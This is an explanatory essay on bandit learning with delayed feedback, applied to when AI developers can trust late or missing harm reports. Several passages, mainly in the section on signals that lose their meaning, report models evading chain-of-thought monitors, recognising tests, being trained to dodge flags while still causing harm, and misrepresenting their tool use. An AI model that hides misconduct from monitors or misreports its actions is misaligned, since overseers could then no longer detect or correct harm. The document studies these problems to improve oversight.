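Taken literally, the assumption of a clean break between versions is too pessimistic for most families of models, because successive versions usually share training data, methods and safeguards. If the transcription tool mishears rare drug names because its training recordings contain few of them, a successor trained on similar recordings will probably mishear them too. A report that comes too late for the old model's patients can then still serve as a warning about the new one. But a successor can also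 have faults its predecessor could not have had. A version that writes directly into patients' records can delete an allergy warning, and experience with a version that only transcribes would not reveal how often this happens. OpenAI's caution that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones seems about right.

The usefulness of late evidence depends on how much each model has in common with the next, which the lag ratio does not measure. Suppose there are two options, and each new model leaves the better one unchanged with probability 0.9. In the two-month case, the evidence on January's version arrives in July, after three replacements. The option that was better in January is still better in July with probability (1 + 0.8³)/2, or about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the evidence is useful even at a lag ratio of 3. If each new model preserves the better option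 with probability only 0.6, the figure falls to 50.4%, which is barely better than guessing.

Research on learners that face a series of bandit problems confirms that carrying knowledge from one task to the next can help, though it mostly concerns a different kind of knowledge. In *Lifelong Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2020), a learner uses its experience of earlier tasks to decide how much to explore in the next. In simulations with five options and 1,000 rounds per task, a simple rule performed almost as well as a learner that knew the best amount of exploration from the start. However, the learner had 10,000 tasks to practise on, and a developer that releases six models a year would need more than 1,600 years to release that many.

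A learner can get started faster by basing its first estimate of a new option on how past options turned out. In another of their experiments, with 100 tasks, the learner did better when it assumed that a new option was about as good as the median of past options than when it began by trying every option once. The best starting assumption varied from problem to problem and made little difference when there were few options. By the same reasoning, a developer would assume that its next model will have roughly the rate of faults that its previous ones turned out to have. That is sensible for ordinary faults, but if the previous models could not do much harm, their record is a poor guide to a model that can.

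### How often the best option changes

A new model may change every payoff without changing which decision is best. Suppose each version of a chatbot is more useful than the last and makes different mistakes, but limited release is still the best choice for all of them. The developer then does not have to relearn the best choice for each version.

For the case without delay, Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) proved in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* that a learner choosing among K options over T rounds can keep its dynamic regret to about √(K(S + 1)T) without knowing S in advance, where S counts only the changes in which option is best. Their algorithm, a form of successive elimination, picks at random among the remaining options and occasionally retries rejected ones. It compares two options only over periods when it could have picked either, so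 that a period when every option does badly does not count against the one in use. Ruling out every option indicates that the best one has changed, so the algorithm then starts again.

Suppose that full release is best for the first four of the ten models, limited release for the next three, and full release for the last three. The best option changes twice, so S = 2, and the noise term falls from 447 to √(2 × 3 × 10,000) ≈ 245. If the same substitution were valid in the delay term, that term would fall from 10D to 3D. The bound would then be about 545 for a lag of 100 rounds, and about 3,250 instead of 10,000 for a lag of 1,000. The relevant cycle would be 3,333 rounds, even though a new model is released every 1,000.

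Replacing Γ with S is an inference, because the model of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues has no delay. It is safe enough as a lower bound, since payoffs might change only when the best option does, and the bound of Vernade and colleagues then applies. But it remains unproved that an algorithm can do nearly this well when reports are late and the other payoffs keep shifting. The developer also learns whether a release changed the best option only D rounds later. If it always assumes that the previous best option is still best, it will be wrong for about D rounds each time the best option changes, which is tolerable as long as a single round cannot do very much damage.

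If a company releases a model every two months and feedback on harms takes six months, the ratio of feedback lag to release interval is 3. But if only a major redesign every eighteen months changes the choice between limited and full release, the relevant ratio is 6/18, or one third. Using the release interval can also understate the ratio, because the best option may change without a release, as when fraudsters find a new use for an unchanged model.

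Visible changes in payoffs can be misleading because they don't always change which option is better. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo (2023) simulated two options whose payoffs shared a fast-moving part and each had a slower part of its own. Over 1,000 periods both payoffs varied widely, but the better option changed only five times. The algorithms they tested did worse when the individual parts moved faster, but the speed of the shared part did not affect their performance. In deployment, the shared part might be a rise in complaints about all AI products after a scandal, which doesn't help identify the better release policy.

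Min and Russo's general result concerns how unpredictable the sequence of best options is. The sequence can be predictable even if the best option changes often. If fraud makes limited release the better choice every December, a developer who knows this can switch to it on December 1 without waiting for reports. Min and Russo suggest that a company may learn such patterns from the thousands of tests it has already run. Major models are released much less often, so their developers have fewer past cases to learn from.

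Even a change in the best option may not matter. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2021) independently obtained a similar result and then went further, counting a change only when no *safe* option is left. An option is safe as long as its total shortfall against the best of K options stays below √(Km) over every interval of m rounds. When there are two options, an option that trails the best by 0.1 in every round is safe for 200 rounds, and an option that trails by 0.01 is safe for 20,000. A cautious release policy could therefore be a reasonable choice across many models, even if it is never quite the best for any of them. A follow-up, *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, adapts the count to an unlimited supply of options, where a better untried one may always exist.

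Some developers change their systems a little every week and have no distinct releases to count. The regret added by delay then depends on how far payoffs move during one lag. If no option's average payoff moves by more than v in a round, the option that was best D rounds ago can now trail the best by at most 2vD. If payoffs drift by a total of 1 over 10,000 rounds, a lag of 100 rounds adds at most about 200 to regret, compared with 1,000 for ten fresh starts. Delayed feedback adds less regret with small updates than with large replacements, provided that the updates have small effects.

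### Options that expire

So far, a new model has changed the payoffs of a fixed set of options. One can instead treat each model as an option that is available for a while and then disappears. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) introduced this approach for online advertisements, which disappear when a campaign ends or its budget runs out. In one version, each option has a constant chance p of expiring after every round, so it lasts 1/p rounds on average, and an untried option is always available.

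If a single trial reveals an option's payoff, the best strategy is simple. The learner tries new options until it finds one whose payoff is above a certain threshold, then keeps that option until it expires. When payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward can be at most 1/(1 + √p), where p is 1 divided by an option's lifetime in rounds. The threshold equals this maximum, so the learner should accept lower payoffs when options expire sooner. For options that last 100 rounds, the threshold is 0.91, and the learner tries about eleven options on average to find one worth keeping. For options that last four rounds, the threshold is 0.67, and the learner tries about three.

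Even with perfectly accurate feedback, some loss per round remains, and it can be severe. If one option in twenty is good and options last twenty rounds on average, the learner spends about half its time searching. When results are noisy, it has to try each option several times, and Chakrabarti and colleagues let it drop an option early once that option can no longer reach the threshold. They also point out that ordinary bandit algorithms put far too much effort into finding the very best option, since an option's lifetime limits how much can be gained from it.

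In their study of lock-screen cards, Jia and colleagues give a policy whose guaranteed average loss is smaller when items stay available longer. With 10,000 displays and 100 new items per round, the policy guarantees an average loss of about 0.1 if items stay for one round after the one in which they arrive, and about 0.016 if they stay for nine, leaving out constants and logarithms. When there are too many new items to test properly, it tests a random selection and ignores the rest. In a field experiment, a version of the policy produced 7.48% more click-throughs than the platform's existing recommender.

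These algorithms all receive feedback immediately. When feedback is delayed, less of an option's lifetime remains once the results arrive. If a model lasts 1,000 rounds and takes 400 to assess, the developer has only 600 rounds left to act on the results.

Tracà, Rudin and Yan (2019), in *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits*, study options that are close to expiring. Their algorithms use the expiry date, which a developer often knows, to avoid experiments whose results would come too late to be useful. One algorithm experiments only with options whose remaining life is in the longest 30%. The other is a form of UCB that shrinks the bonus for uncertainty as expiry approaches, so an option near its end gets chosen only if it already looks good. Both did better than the versions that ignored expiry dates when tested on records of which news articles Yahoo's readers clicked.

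The regret bound for the UCB version counts, for each option, either the number of rounds it is available or the number of trials needed to tell it apart from the best option, whichever is smaller. If the exploration bonus has not been reduced, an option that is worse by 0.1 and 1,000 rounds old would take about 5,500 trials. If it expires before then, the bound allows for the learner mistakenly choosing it in every round it is available.

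When feedback takes D rounds to arrive, the same reasoning rules out experiments somewhat earlier, because a trial that begins fewer than D rounds before a model's replacement cannot affect any decision about that model. The trial may still be worth running for what it shows about the successor. Tracà and colleagues similarly find that options that disappear only temporarily are worth experimenting with up to the last moment, because the results will be useful when the options return. Results about a fault that the successor inherits are useful for the same reason.

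### Deciding when the evidence comes too late

If the feedback delay is longer than a model's life and little of what is learned about one model applies to the next, using a model teaches the developer nothing that could improve a decision about it. The developer has to decide from its prior beliefs. With the payoffs of the earlier six-round example, it should choose full release only if it puts the probability of harm below one half. In this case, the chance to learn from deployment does not justify accepting more risk.

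*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows how an algorithm can go wrong by ignoring how soon its information will expire. In each round, a player tosses one of two coins and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and in each round there is a 99% chance that it is replaced by a new coin chosen the same way. One toss reveals which type the second coin is, but that coin will almost certainly be gone by the next round. The player should therefore stick to the first coin and earn an average of 99 cents a round. Thompson sampling, a popular rule that randomly draws a plausible payoff for each option and picks the option with the highest, tosses the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents a round on average.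 Methods that only forget old results faster make the same mistake. The paper proposes a rule that gives less weight to information that will soon expire.

The example supports relying on a familiar option only because that option is good. If the first coin landed heads 20% of the time, the player should toss the second coin in every round, though again not in order to learn anything.

A developer may want to depart from a trusted policy only on strong evidence. *Prudent-Banker* does this by mixing the trusted policy, or baseline, with an experimental learner and giving the learner more weight once the baseline looks clearly worse. It requires a wider margin of evidence when more feedback is outstanding, to allow for a "hidden debt" of losses not yet seen. Its regret against the baseline then stays almost constant. But the margin can be very wide. With a lag of 100 rounds and a baseline that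 chooses every option at least 10% of the time, the formula implies that the algorithm would normally need at least 80,000 rounds before it moved away from the baseline. The baseline also can't be a policy of always holding. Such a policy gives the developer no evidence about the other options, and an earlier theorem cited in the paper rules out almost constant regret against any single fixed option unless the algorithm accepts regret against the others that grows in proportion to T.

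When the best option changes too fast to follow, Min and Russo suggest aiming for a good-enough choice that changes more slowly, since a learner can still do as well as that. For a developer, this might mean looking for safeguards that work tolerably on every model instead of the ideal release policy for each.

The developer can also change the lag ratio. With a six-month lag and a two-month cycle, either releasing once a year or cutting the lag to one month would lower the ratio from 3 to 0.5. A longer cycle also leaves more time to learn about each model, so the two changes are not quite equivalent. In the example with ten models and a lag of 100 rounds, halving the lag lowers the bound from 1,447 to 947, while doubling the cycle lowers it to 816. Holding back every second model has the same effect as doubling the cycle.

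However, regret makes the longer cycle look better than it is, because the benchmark leaves out models that the developer never released. If each new model, at its best, is worth g more per round than the one before, skipping every other model leaves users one generation behind half the time, so they lose an average of g/2 per round. If we treat the bound as the actual regret, doubling the cycle lowers it by about 0.063 per round, so doubling is worthwhile only if g is below about 0.13. A developer who expects larger gains than that from each model would do better to work on shortening the lag.

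## Using early signals in place of late outcomes

A developer that cannot get evidence of harm sooner may still be able to observe something that predicts the harm. For example, doctors correct mistakes in the hospital transcription tool's notes on the same day, but an injury from a mistake they missed may take six months to be discovered. If days with many corrections have tended to produce more injuries, a rise in corrections is a reason to act before any injuries are reported.

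A decision leads to an early signal and then to a late outcome. For example, after a developer picks a version of a medical chatbot, tests before release show how often it recommends a dangerous dose, and hospitals find out much later how many patients took one. When a companion app is released more widely, complaints arrive within days and clinical studies after a year or more. When a company lets coding agents work on its own systems, an automated monitor flags suspicious sessions immediately, but investigators may need months to learn which sessions did damage.

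OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. To forecast harm from this early signal, a developer also needs to know how much harm is associated with a flag and whether a flag means the same thing for both models.

### Two links that change at different speeds

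Vernade and colleagues turn this chain into a model. In each round the learner picks an option a, sees one of S possible signals at once, and receives the payoff D rounds later. Write $p_t(s\mid a)$ for the chance that option a produces signal s in round t, and $\theta_s$ for the average payoff that follows signal s. The average payoff of the option is then

$$\rho_t(a)=\sum_{s} p_t(s\mid a)\,\theta_s .$$

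The signal probabilities can change abruptly, as they might when a new speech model arrives, but the payoff for each signal stays fixed. Another assumption is that the option affects the payoff only through the signal, so a day with many corrections must be equally dangerous whichever speech model and configuration produced it.

Their simulations use four options and three signals. With labels borrowed from the transcription tool, the numbers are:

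| Configuration | Few corrections (worth 0.8) | Some corrections (worth 0.4) | Many corrections (worth 0.2) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.34 |

The learner must estimate the signal probabilities, and it uses only the last W rounds (a sliding window) because older counts may describe a model no longer in use. It must also estimate each signal's payoff, which it does by averaging all the late outcomes that have arrived for that signal since the start, whichever option or model produced them. As in UCB, it adjusts both estimates in the option's favour to allow for uncertainty. It then combines them using the formula and picks the option with the highest result.

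Now suppose a new speech model swaps the first two rows of the table. As old rounds drop out of the window, the counts begin to show that configuration 2 produces few corrections on 80% of days. The algorithm has already learned from the old model that such days have a value of 0.8, so it can raise its estimate for configuration 2 to 0.70 before any injury reports about the new model arrive. It has to wait for delayed reports only at the beginning, before it has learned the signals' values.

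The regret bound has the same structure. Without constants and logarithms, it is

$$R_T \;\lesssim\; W\Gamma + T\sqrt{\frac{KS}{W}} + \sqrt{ST} + S(D+1).$$

The number of changes, Γ, multiplies the window W but not the delay D, whereas each change adds D to the lower bound for learners without signals. A change still worsens performance somewhat, because the window mixes old counts with new ones for up to W rounds. A shorter window reduces this effect but leaves fewer rounds to count, which raises the second term.

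These proven bounds are weak over short horizons. In the earlier example with ten models, two options and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound with five signals and the best window is about 4,660 for a lag of 100, while the lower bound for learners without signals is 1,447. For a lag of 1,000, the two bounds are about 9,160 and 10,000. Vernade and colleagues conjecture that the best possible regret is only about √((Γ + 1)KST) + D, which would be 1,100 and 2,000 for the two lags.

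### Eight thousand rounds with three changes

The algorithm did much better in simulations than its bound suggests. Vernade and colleagues ran the setup in the table for 8,000 rounds, and the best option changed at rounds 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. They tried lags of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds, with a window of 800, and averaged the results over 50 runs. At every lag, the algorithm beat both ordinary UCB and a sliding-window version of UCB. Neither of these used the signals, and their regret rose in proportion to the number of rounds. At long lags, the regret of a UCB learner that was given the time of each change and restarted at once also rose in proportion to the number of rounds.

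The researchers chose the window in a separate trial. If the window was too short, the algorithm never settled on a good option, and if it was longer than 1,000 rounds, the results varied much more between runs. A developer would have to choose a window without knowing how often its environment will change.

Each stable stretch lasted 2,000 rounds, so the lag ratio never exceeded 0.5. The opening case has a ratio of 3, well outside that range. In theory the method still works there, because reports on retired models help establish what outcome each signal predicts.

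### When some of the harm bypasses the signal

The assumption that a signal captures everything relevant about an option will rarely hold exactly. To see how much this matters, Vernade and colleagues violated the assumption in a share α of the rounds by making the signal random and the payoff depend directly on the option.

The first experiments used configurations 1 and 2, with no changes and no delay. In the unfavourable case, the signals favoured configuration 1, but its direct payoff was 0.1, against 0.9 for configuration 2. The algorithm did at least as well as UCB at α = 10% but failed at 30%, where UCB, which uses only payoffs, learned the right choice. When the direct payoffs favoured the same configuration as the signals, the algorithm still learned the right choice at 30%, though with more regret than UCB.

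At 10%, configuration 1 is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.64 and configuration 2 is worth 0.47, so the configuration with the better signals is also the better one. At 30%, configuration 1 is worth 0.52 and configuration 2 is worth 0.56, so configuration 2 is now better, but the algorithm still chooses configuration 1 for its signals. More data doesn't correct the mistake, because configuration 1 keeps producing the better signals.

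The researchers then restored the changes and a lag of 500 rounds, with all four options, and this time configuration 4 had the high direct payoff. The algorithm clearly beat both versions of UCB when α was 10% and still learned reasonably fast at 30%, but none of the tested methods solved the problem at 50% or more. The result at 30% looks better than in the simpler test because configuration 1 was still slightly ahead of configuration 4, at 0.52 to 0.51. Configuration 4 overtakes it only when α passes 31%.

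No single error percentage is therefore safe for a developer to apply to its own signals. An imperfect signal can be good enough when one release is far better than another, but if the two are close, a small harm that the signal misses can reverse the choice.

### A link that shifts

A signal can also change its meaning over time. Esposito and colleagues worked out the effect on regret against the best fixed option. If the loss that follows each of S signals comes from a fixed distribution, regret is of order

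$$\sqrt{(K+\min\{S,D\})\,T},$$

apart from logarithms. This holds even if the signals that each option produces follow an arbitrary sequence. If the losses that follow the signals can shift arbitrarily, regret is of order √((K + D)T), the same as without any signals.

For K = 2 options, S = 5 signals, a lag of D = 100 and T = 10,000 rounds, the stable link gives √(7 × 10,000) ≈ 265 and the shifting link gives √(102 × 10,000) ≈ 1,010. The 265 excludes a start-up penalty of about (D + 1)√S, here 226, for learning what each signal implies about the outcome. This penalty does not grow with T, so it matters less over longer horizons.

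Esposito and colleagues' method works with any bandit algorithm that can handle delayed feedback. Once at least D outcomes have arrived for a signal, the method immediately gives the algorithm the average loss for that signal in place of the outcome still to come. Until then, the algorithm waits for each outcome as usual. Its total delay over the whole run is at most 2SD² = 100,000 rounds in the example, compared with DT = 1,000,000 without signals.

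Signals are useless when their link to losses can shift, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are two options and each always produces its own signal. From the signal, the learner learns only which option it chose, which it already knew, and an adversary can change the losses just as it could without signals.

Having more signals also makes learning slower. The figure of 265 rises to 721 with 50 signals instead of five, and to 1,010 with 100 or more. In the researchers' simulations with a lag of 100, the advantage of using signals shrank as their number rose from four to twelve. A developer that sorts complaints into a hundred categories has to learn what each one indicates about the later outcome. Broad categories are faster to learn, but their meaning is more likely to change. For example, if the developer counts all complaints together, a new model that produces fewer complaints about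 tone and more about wrong doses will change what a complaint indicates.

### Outcomes that arrive in instalments

Sometimes parts of the late outcome can be observed early. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep returning to over 60 days, but it can't wait 60 days to judge a new show. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from each day's listening as it comes in, without assuming that the early days perfectly predict the later ones.

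For each show, the method forecasts how many listeners will return on each of the 60 days and tracks the uncertainty of each forecast. The starting forecasts come from past shows, as do estimates of how strongly return rates on different days rise and fall together. When data for day 5 arrive, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the forecast and uncertainty for every later day. If return rates on days 5 and 50 were closely correlated in the past, a high rate on day 5 raises the forecast for day 50 a great deal. To make a recommendation, the method applies Thompson sampling to the probability distributions of 60-day totals that these forecasts and their uncertainties imply.

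The regret bound is the usual bound for late outcomes multiplied by $e^{-V}$, where V measures how much the partial outcomes reduce uncertainty about the final one. Suppose there is only one early measurement, its average is known exactly because many users have responded, and no final outcomes have arrived. If the early and final averages have a correlation of ρ across shows, the multiplier is √(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9 the multiplier is 0.44, but at 0.5 it is 0.87, so a moderately good predictor lowers the bound by only 13%.

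Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 8.77 million listening records, using 200 shows to form the starting beliefs and another 200 to check the forecasts. In simulations built from these records, the method had only slightly more regret than a learner given all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm that used only whether listeners returned on the second day kept choosing inferior shows.

Another simulation offered 60 shows at a time and replaced the oldest one every day, so each show was available for 60 days. The full outcome took about as long to arrive, which makes the lag ratio roughly 1. Waiting for full outcomes worked no better than relying on the second day, but using the partial outcomes cut regret by more than half.

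Spotify then ran a two-month trial with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, the new method raised the number of days users listened per recommendation shown by over 50% compared with a system that waited for full outcomes. Across all shows on that part of the home page, the gain was 7%. The trial version ranked shows by their forecasts and did no deliberate exploration, so the trial tested the method's forecasting but not the full bandit algorithm.

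The method needs good starting beliefs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with uninformative ones, it did about as badly as waiting for the full outcome. Spotify had hundreds of past shows to learn them from, but an AI developer may have fewer than ten past models with known long-run harms. Early listening also counts towards the 60-day total, so the early signal is part of the outcome, whereas a complaint about a chatbot's tone is not part of a later injury.

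### Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

Tests before release are the earliest signals a developer can get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. One reason is that a test covers only some of the ways a user might phrase a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways and found that rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

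Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. In the terms of the signal model, before anyone uses a new model, the simulation estimates how often it will produce each signal, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a window of recent rounds to fill.

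When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test uses conversations that had caused trouble before and covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For changes of that size in disallowed content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%, barely better than chance.

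The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did about as well on average as assuming that every rate would be the same as the previous model's. It did better mainly where rates changed a lot, which is also where a warning is most useful. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers may be able to fix.

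Another weakness of traditional tests is that models can often recognise them. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results don't reliably predict its behaviour in use, and the simulation gives it fewer clues that it is being tested.

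Outside auditors don't have a company's private conversations. When the forecasts used an older public collection of chats instead, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they identified the better of two models 64% of the time. Such forecasts could give a regulator some useful warning, but not much more.

These results cover only the first link of the chain, because the grader counted bad replies and nobody followed up on how they affected the people who received them. Even with perfect forecasts of bad replies, the developer would still need late outcomes to learn how much harm each kind does. A simulation can also miss very rare failures. If a disastrous reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

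### Signals that lose their meaning

An early signal can stop predicting the late outcome when a new model makes different mistakes. Suppose the old speech model garbled words, which doctors noticed and corrected, while its successor writes fluent sentences that name the wrong drug. Doctors make fewer corrections because the new mistakes are harder to see. The algorithm would count the drop in corrections as an improvement and recommend the more dangerous model.

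AI monitoring may be starting to have this problem. Some monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before answering. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, so Astra's lower number of flags may well reflect better behaviour. But a developer that used Sol's ratio of harm to flags to estimate Astra's harm would be assuming that Astra's misconduct is as visible to monitors as Sol's.

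Training can weaken a signal too. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 sessions with an old model raise a flag, and 30 of those prove harmful, along with 9 of the 900 unflagged ones. The developer trains the next model to raise fewer flags, and the number falls to 20. If the old harm rates still held for flagged and unflagged sessions, harmful sessions would fall from 39 to about 16. But if training only taught the model to avoid whatever triggers the monitor, there are still 39 harmful sessions, about 33 of them unflagged. The harm rate among unflagged sessions has then risen from 1% to 3.4%, and the developer finds out only after the full delay.

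Vernade and colleagues' algorithm would then adjust slowly, because it averages late outcomes over all past models. After equal numbers of sessions with each model, it would estimate the harm rate among unflagged sessions at 2.2%. Forgetting old outcomes would help, but the developer would then have to wait for new late outcomes after each such change.

One precaution is to keep some tests out of training. A test built after training can't have been a target during it, although it becomes one if the developer uses its results to train the next model. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, OpenAI updated it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how another test related to training. OpenAI added that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

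Developers can also check directly how well the signal predicts the outcome. Lee (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, studies a learner that sees the signal first and then decides whether to observe the true outcome, which it can do up to B times in T rounds. It checks more often where the outcome would help it choose between policies and where the signal leaves the most doubt. In one family of two-option problems, a learner that sees the signal before deciding whether to check can keep regret below a fixed limit, while one that must decide beforehand has a worst-case regret of the order of T/B, or 100 for 100 checks in 10,000 rounds. A hospital could similarly reserve its detailed chart reviews for the days on which corrections leave the most doubt. Since a new model may make reassuring signals misleading, the hospital should also review some ordinary days at random. Such reviews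 can uncover unreported harms that have already occurred, but not harms that will take years to develop.

### Harms with no known precursor

For some harms, nobody knows which signal to watch. In the coding-assistant case, a fall in junior hiring may be an early sign of a later shortage of reviewers. But nobody can estimate how large a shortage will follow a given fall in hiring without having seen the whole process at least once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence is particularly sparse on risks that arise when AI interacts with financial, educational or healthcare systems, and that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harms remain limited for most risks. Without such data, a developer can record the early signals but cannot tell how well they predict later harm.

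If a harm has no precursor among the recorded signals, collecting more of the same signals will not reveal it. Vernade and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which a share of payoffs bypassed the signal. When that share was 30%, the method that found the better option was UCB, which ignored the signals and tracked the payoffs themselves. A developer with good early signals therefore still needs to record late outcomes by version, so that it can notice when a release with excellent signals turns out badly.

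## What silence shows when reports are late, missing or misattributed

A release with good early signals and no reports of harm may be harmless, or the reports may not have arrived yet. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 releases that look alike at launch are harmful. The first report of harm from a harmful release takes six months on average, and the chance of a report is the same in every month until one arrives (an exponential lag). After three months, about 61% of the harmful releases still have no report. The releases without reports then include 121 harmful and 800 harmless ones, so the chance that any one of them is harmful is 121/921, or about 13%.

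Write μ for the prior probability of harm and S(t) for the chance that a harmful release would still have no report after t periods. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{no report by }t)=\frac{\mu S(t)}{\mu S(t)+1-\mu}.$$

With μ = 0.2 and $S(t)=e^{-t/6}$, the probability of harm falls from 20% at launch to 13% after three months without a report, 8% after six and 3% after twelve. Silence multiplies the odds of harm by $S(t)$, so it is reassuring only to the extent that a harmful release would have produced a report by then.

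How much silence shows depends partly on how many people the release harms. If a harmful release injures three people at launch and their cases are reported independently, the first report takes two months on average instead of six. After three months without a report, the probability that the release is harmful is then 5% instead of 13%.

### A longer lag than the developer expects

The table shows the probability of harm for a six-month lag, what a developer would believe if it wrongly assumed a two-month lag, and the effect of harms that nobody ever reports.

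| Months without a report | Six-month lag | Belief of a developer who assumes two months | Six-month lag, 30% never reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 8% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 12 | 3% | 0.06% | 9% |
| 24 | 0.5% | below 0.01% | 7% |

Suppose the developer will move from limited to full release once the probability of harm drops below 5%. With a six-month lag, that takes a little over nine months of silence. A developer who mistakenly thinks the lag is two months will expand after about three months, when the probability is still 13%.

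Li and Pei (2020), in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Three weeks after Georgia, Florida and Arizona reopened, cases and hospitalisations had fallen, and many people concluded that reopening was safe. The numbers began to surge six to eight weeks after the reopenings.

Knowing the average lag is not enough either. If every harm took exactly six months to surface, five months of silence would be no evidence, and the probability would stay at 20% until month six. Real lags can vary widely. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, cite data from the advertising company Criteo, where 35% of sales came within an hour of the advertisement but about 13% came more than two weeks later. If the lags followed an exponential distribution that matched the first figure, almost no sales would come after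 the first day. An exponential distribution fitted better once the analysis accounted for each advertisement's circumstances, which suggests that a developer should estimate lags separately for each kind of harm.

### Harms that nobody reports

Developers never hear about some harms. A patient may not know that software wrote the doctor's note, or may think the illness caused the injury. If a share u of harmful releases never leads to a report, S(t) cannot fall below u, and the probability of harm cannot fall below μu/(μu + 1 − μ). When u is 30%, this lower bound is 7%, so a developer that requires a probability of 5% or less could wait forever. The same is true for any u above 21%.

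More victims lower the floor only if they fail to report for separate reasons. If ten victims each have an independent 30% chance of never reporting, all ten will stay silent about six times in a million. But if nobody can trace this kind of injury to the tool, all ten will always stay silent.

Waiting for more data doesn't help. As Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, an event that always happens but never gets reported produces the same data as an event that never happens. The developer has to check for unreported harm directly. Suppose it audits a random sample of cases, and the audit has a four-in-five chance of uncovering unreported harm if there is any. If the audit finds nothing, the floor on the probability of harm drops from 7% to 1.5%.

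### Telling "no harm" from "not yet"

A learner's feedback is *censored* when the learner sees only the events reported so far. In the advertising model of Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, a company learns of each sale after some delay, but customers who decide not to buy never tell it. An advertisement with no reported sale may have failed, or a sale may still be reported later.

Both simple ways of counting are misleading. If the company averages only the results that have arrived, as in the queue method of Joulani and colleagues, every advertisement has a success rate of 100%, because the company hears only about sales. If it counts silence as failure, recent advertisements look worse than old ones. When the reports are of harm, counting silence as no harm makes the newest release look safest.

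The researchers weight each past decision by the probability that its result would have arrived by now. Suppose hospitals used version A of a transcription tool 1,000 times a year ago and version B 1,000 times three months ago. The developer has received 17 reports of harm from A and 12 from B, so B looks safer. But if reporting delays are exponential with a mean of six months, 86% of the reports on A should have arrived and only 39% of those on B. The 1,000 uses of A therefore count as 865, and those of B as 393. The corrected rates of harm are 17/865, or 2.0%, for A and 12/393, or 3.1%, for B.

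This calculation requires the learner to know the distribution of delays, which the model assumes is the same for every option. The requirement is reasonable in advertising, where a company can estimate the distribution from past sales, but a developer has no such records for a kind of harm that has never happened.

*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that the learner know the delay distribution. The learner waits m rounds for each report, then assumes it will never arrive and ignores it if it does. If a share τ of reports arrives within this window, the learner underestimates every option's rate by the same factor, τ, so it still ranks the options correctly. A window of twice the average delay catches at least half the reports, whatever the shape of the distribution.

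The missing reports still slow down learning. With K unrelated options and T rounds, the lower bound on regret is of order √(KT/τ), so it doubles if the window catches only a quarter of the reports (τ = 1/4) instead of all of them. The upper bound for the researchers' algorithm becomes four times as large, though they suspect a better analysis would improve it. A longer window catches more reports, but the upper bound also includes a term that grows with the window length m.

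A correct ranking of harm rates may also not be enough, because the developer has to weigh harms against benefits. In the opening six-round example, full release brought a benefit of 3 and caused harm of 4 in each round. If only a quarter of the harm surfaces within the window, full release appears to be worth 2 a round, more than the 1 from limited release.

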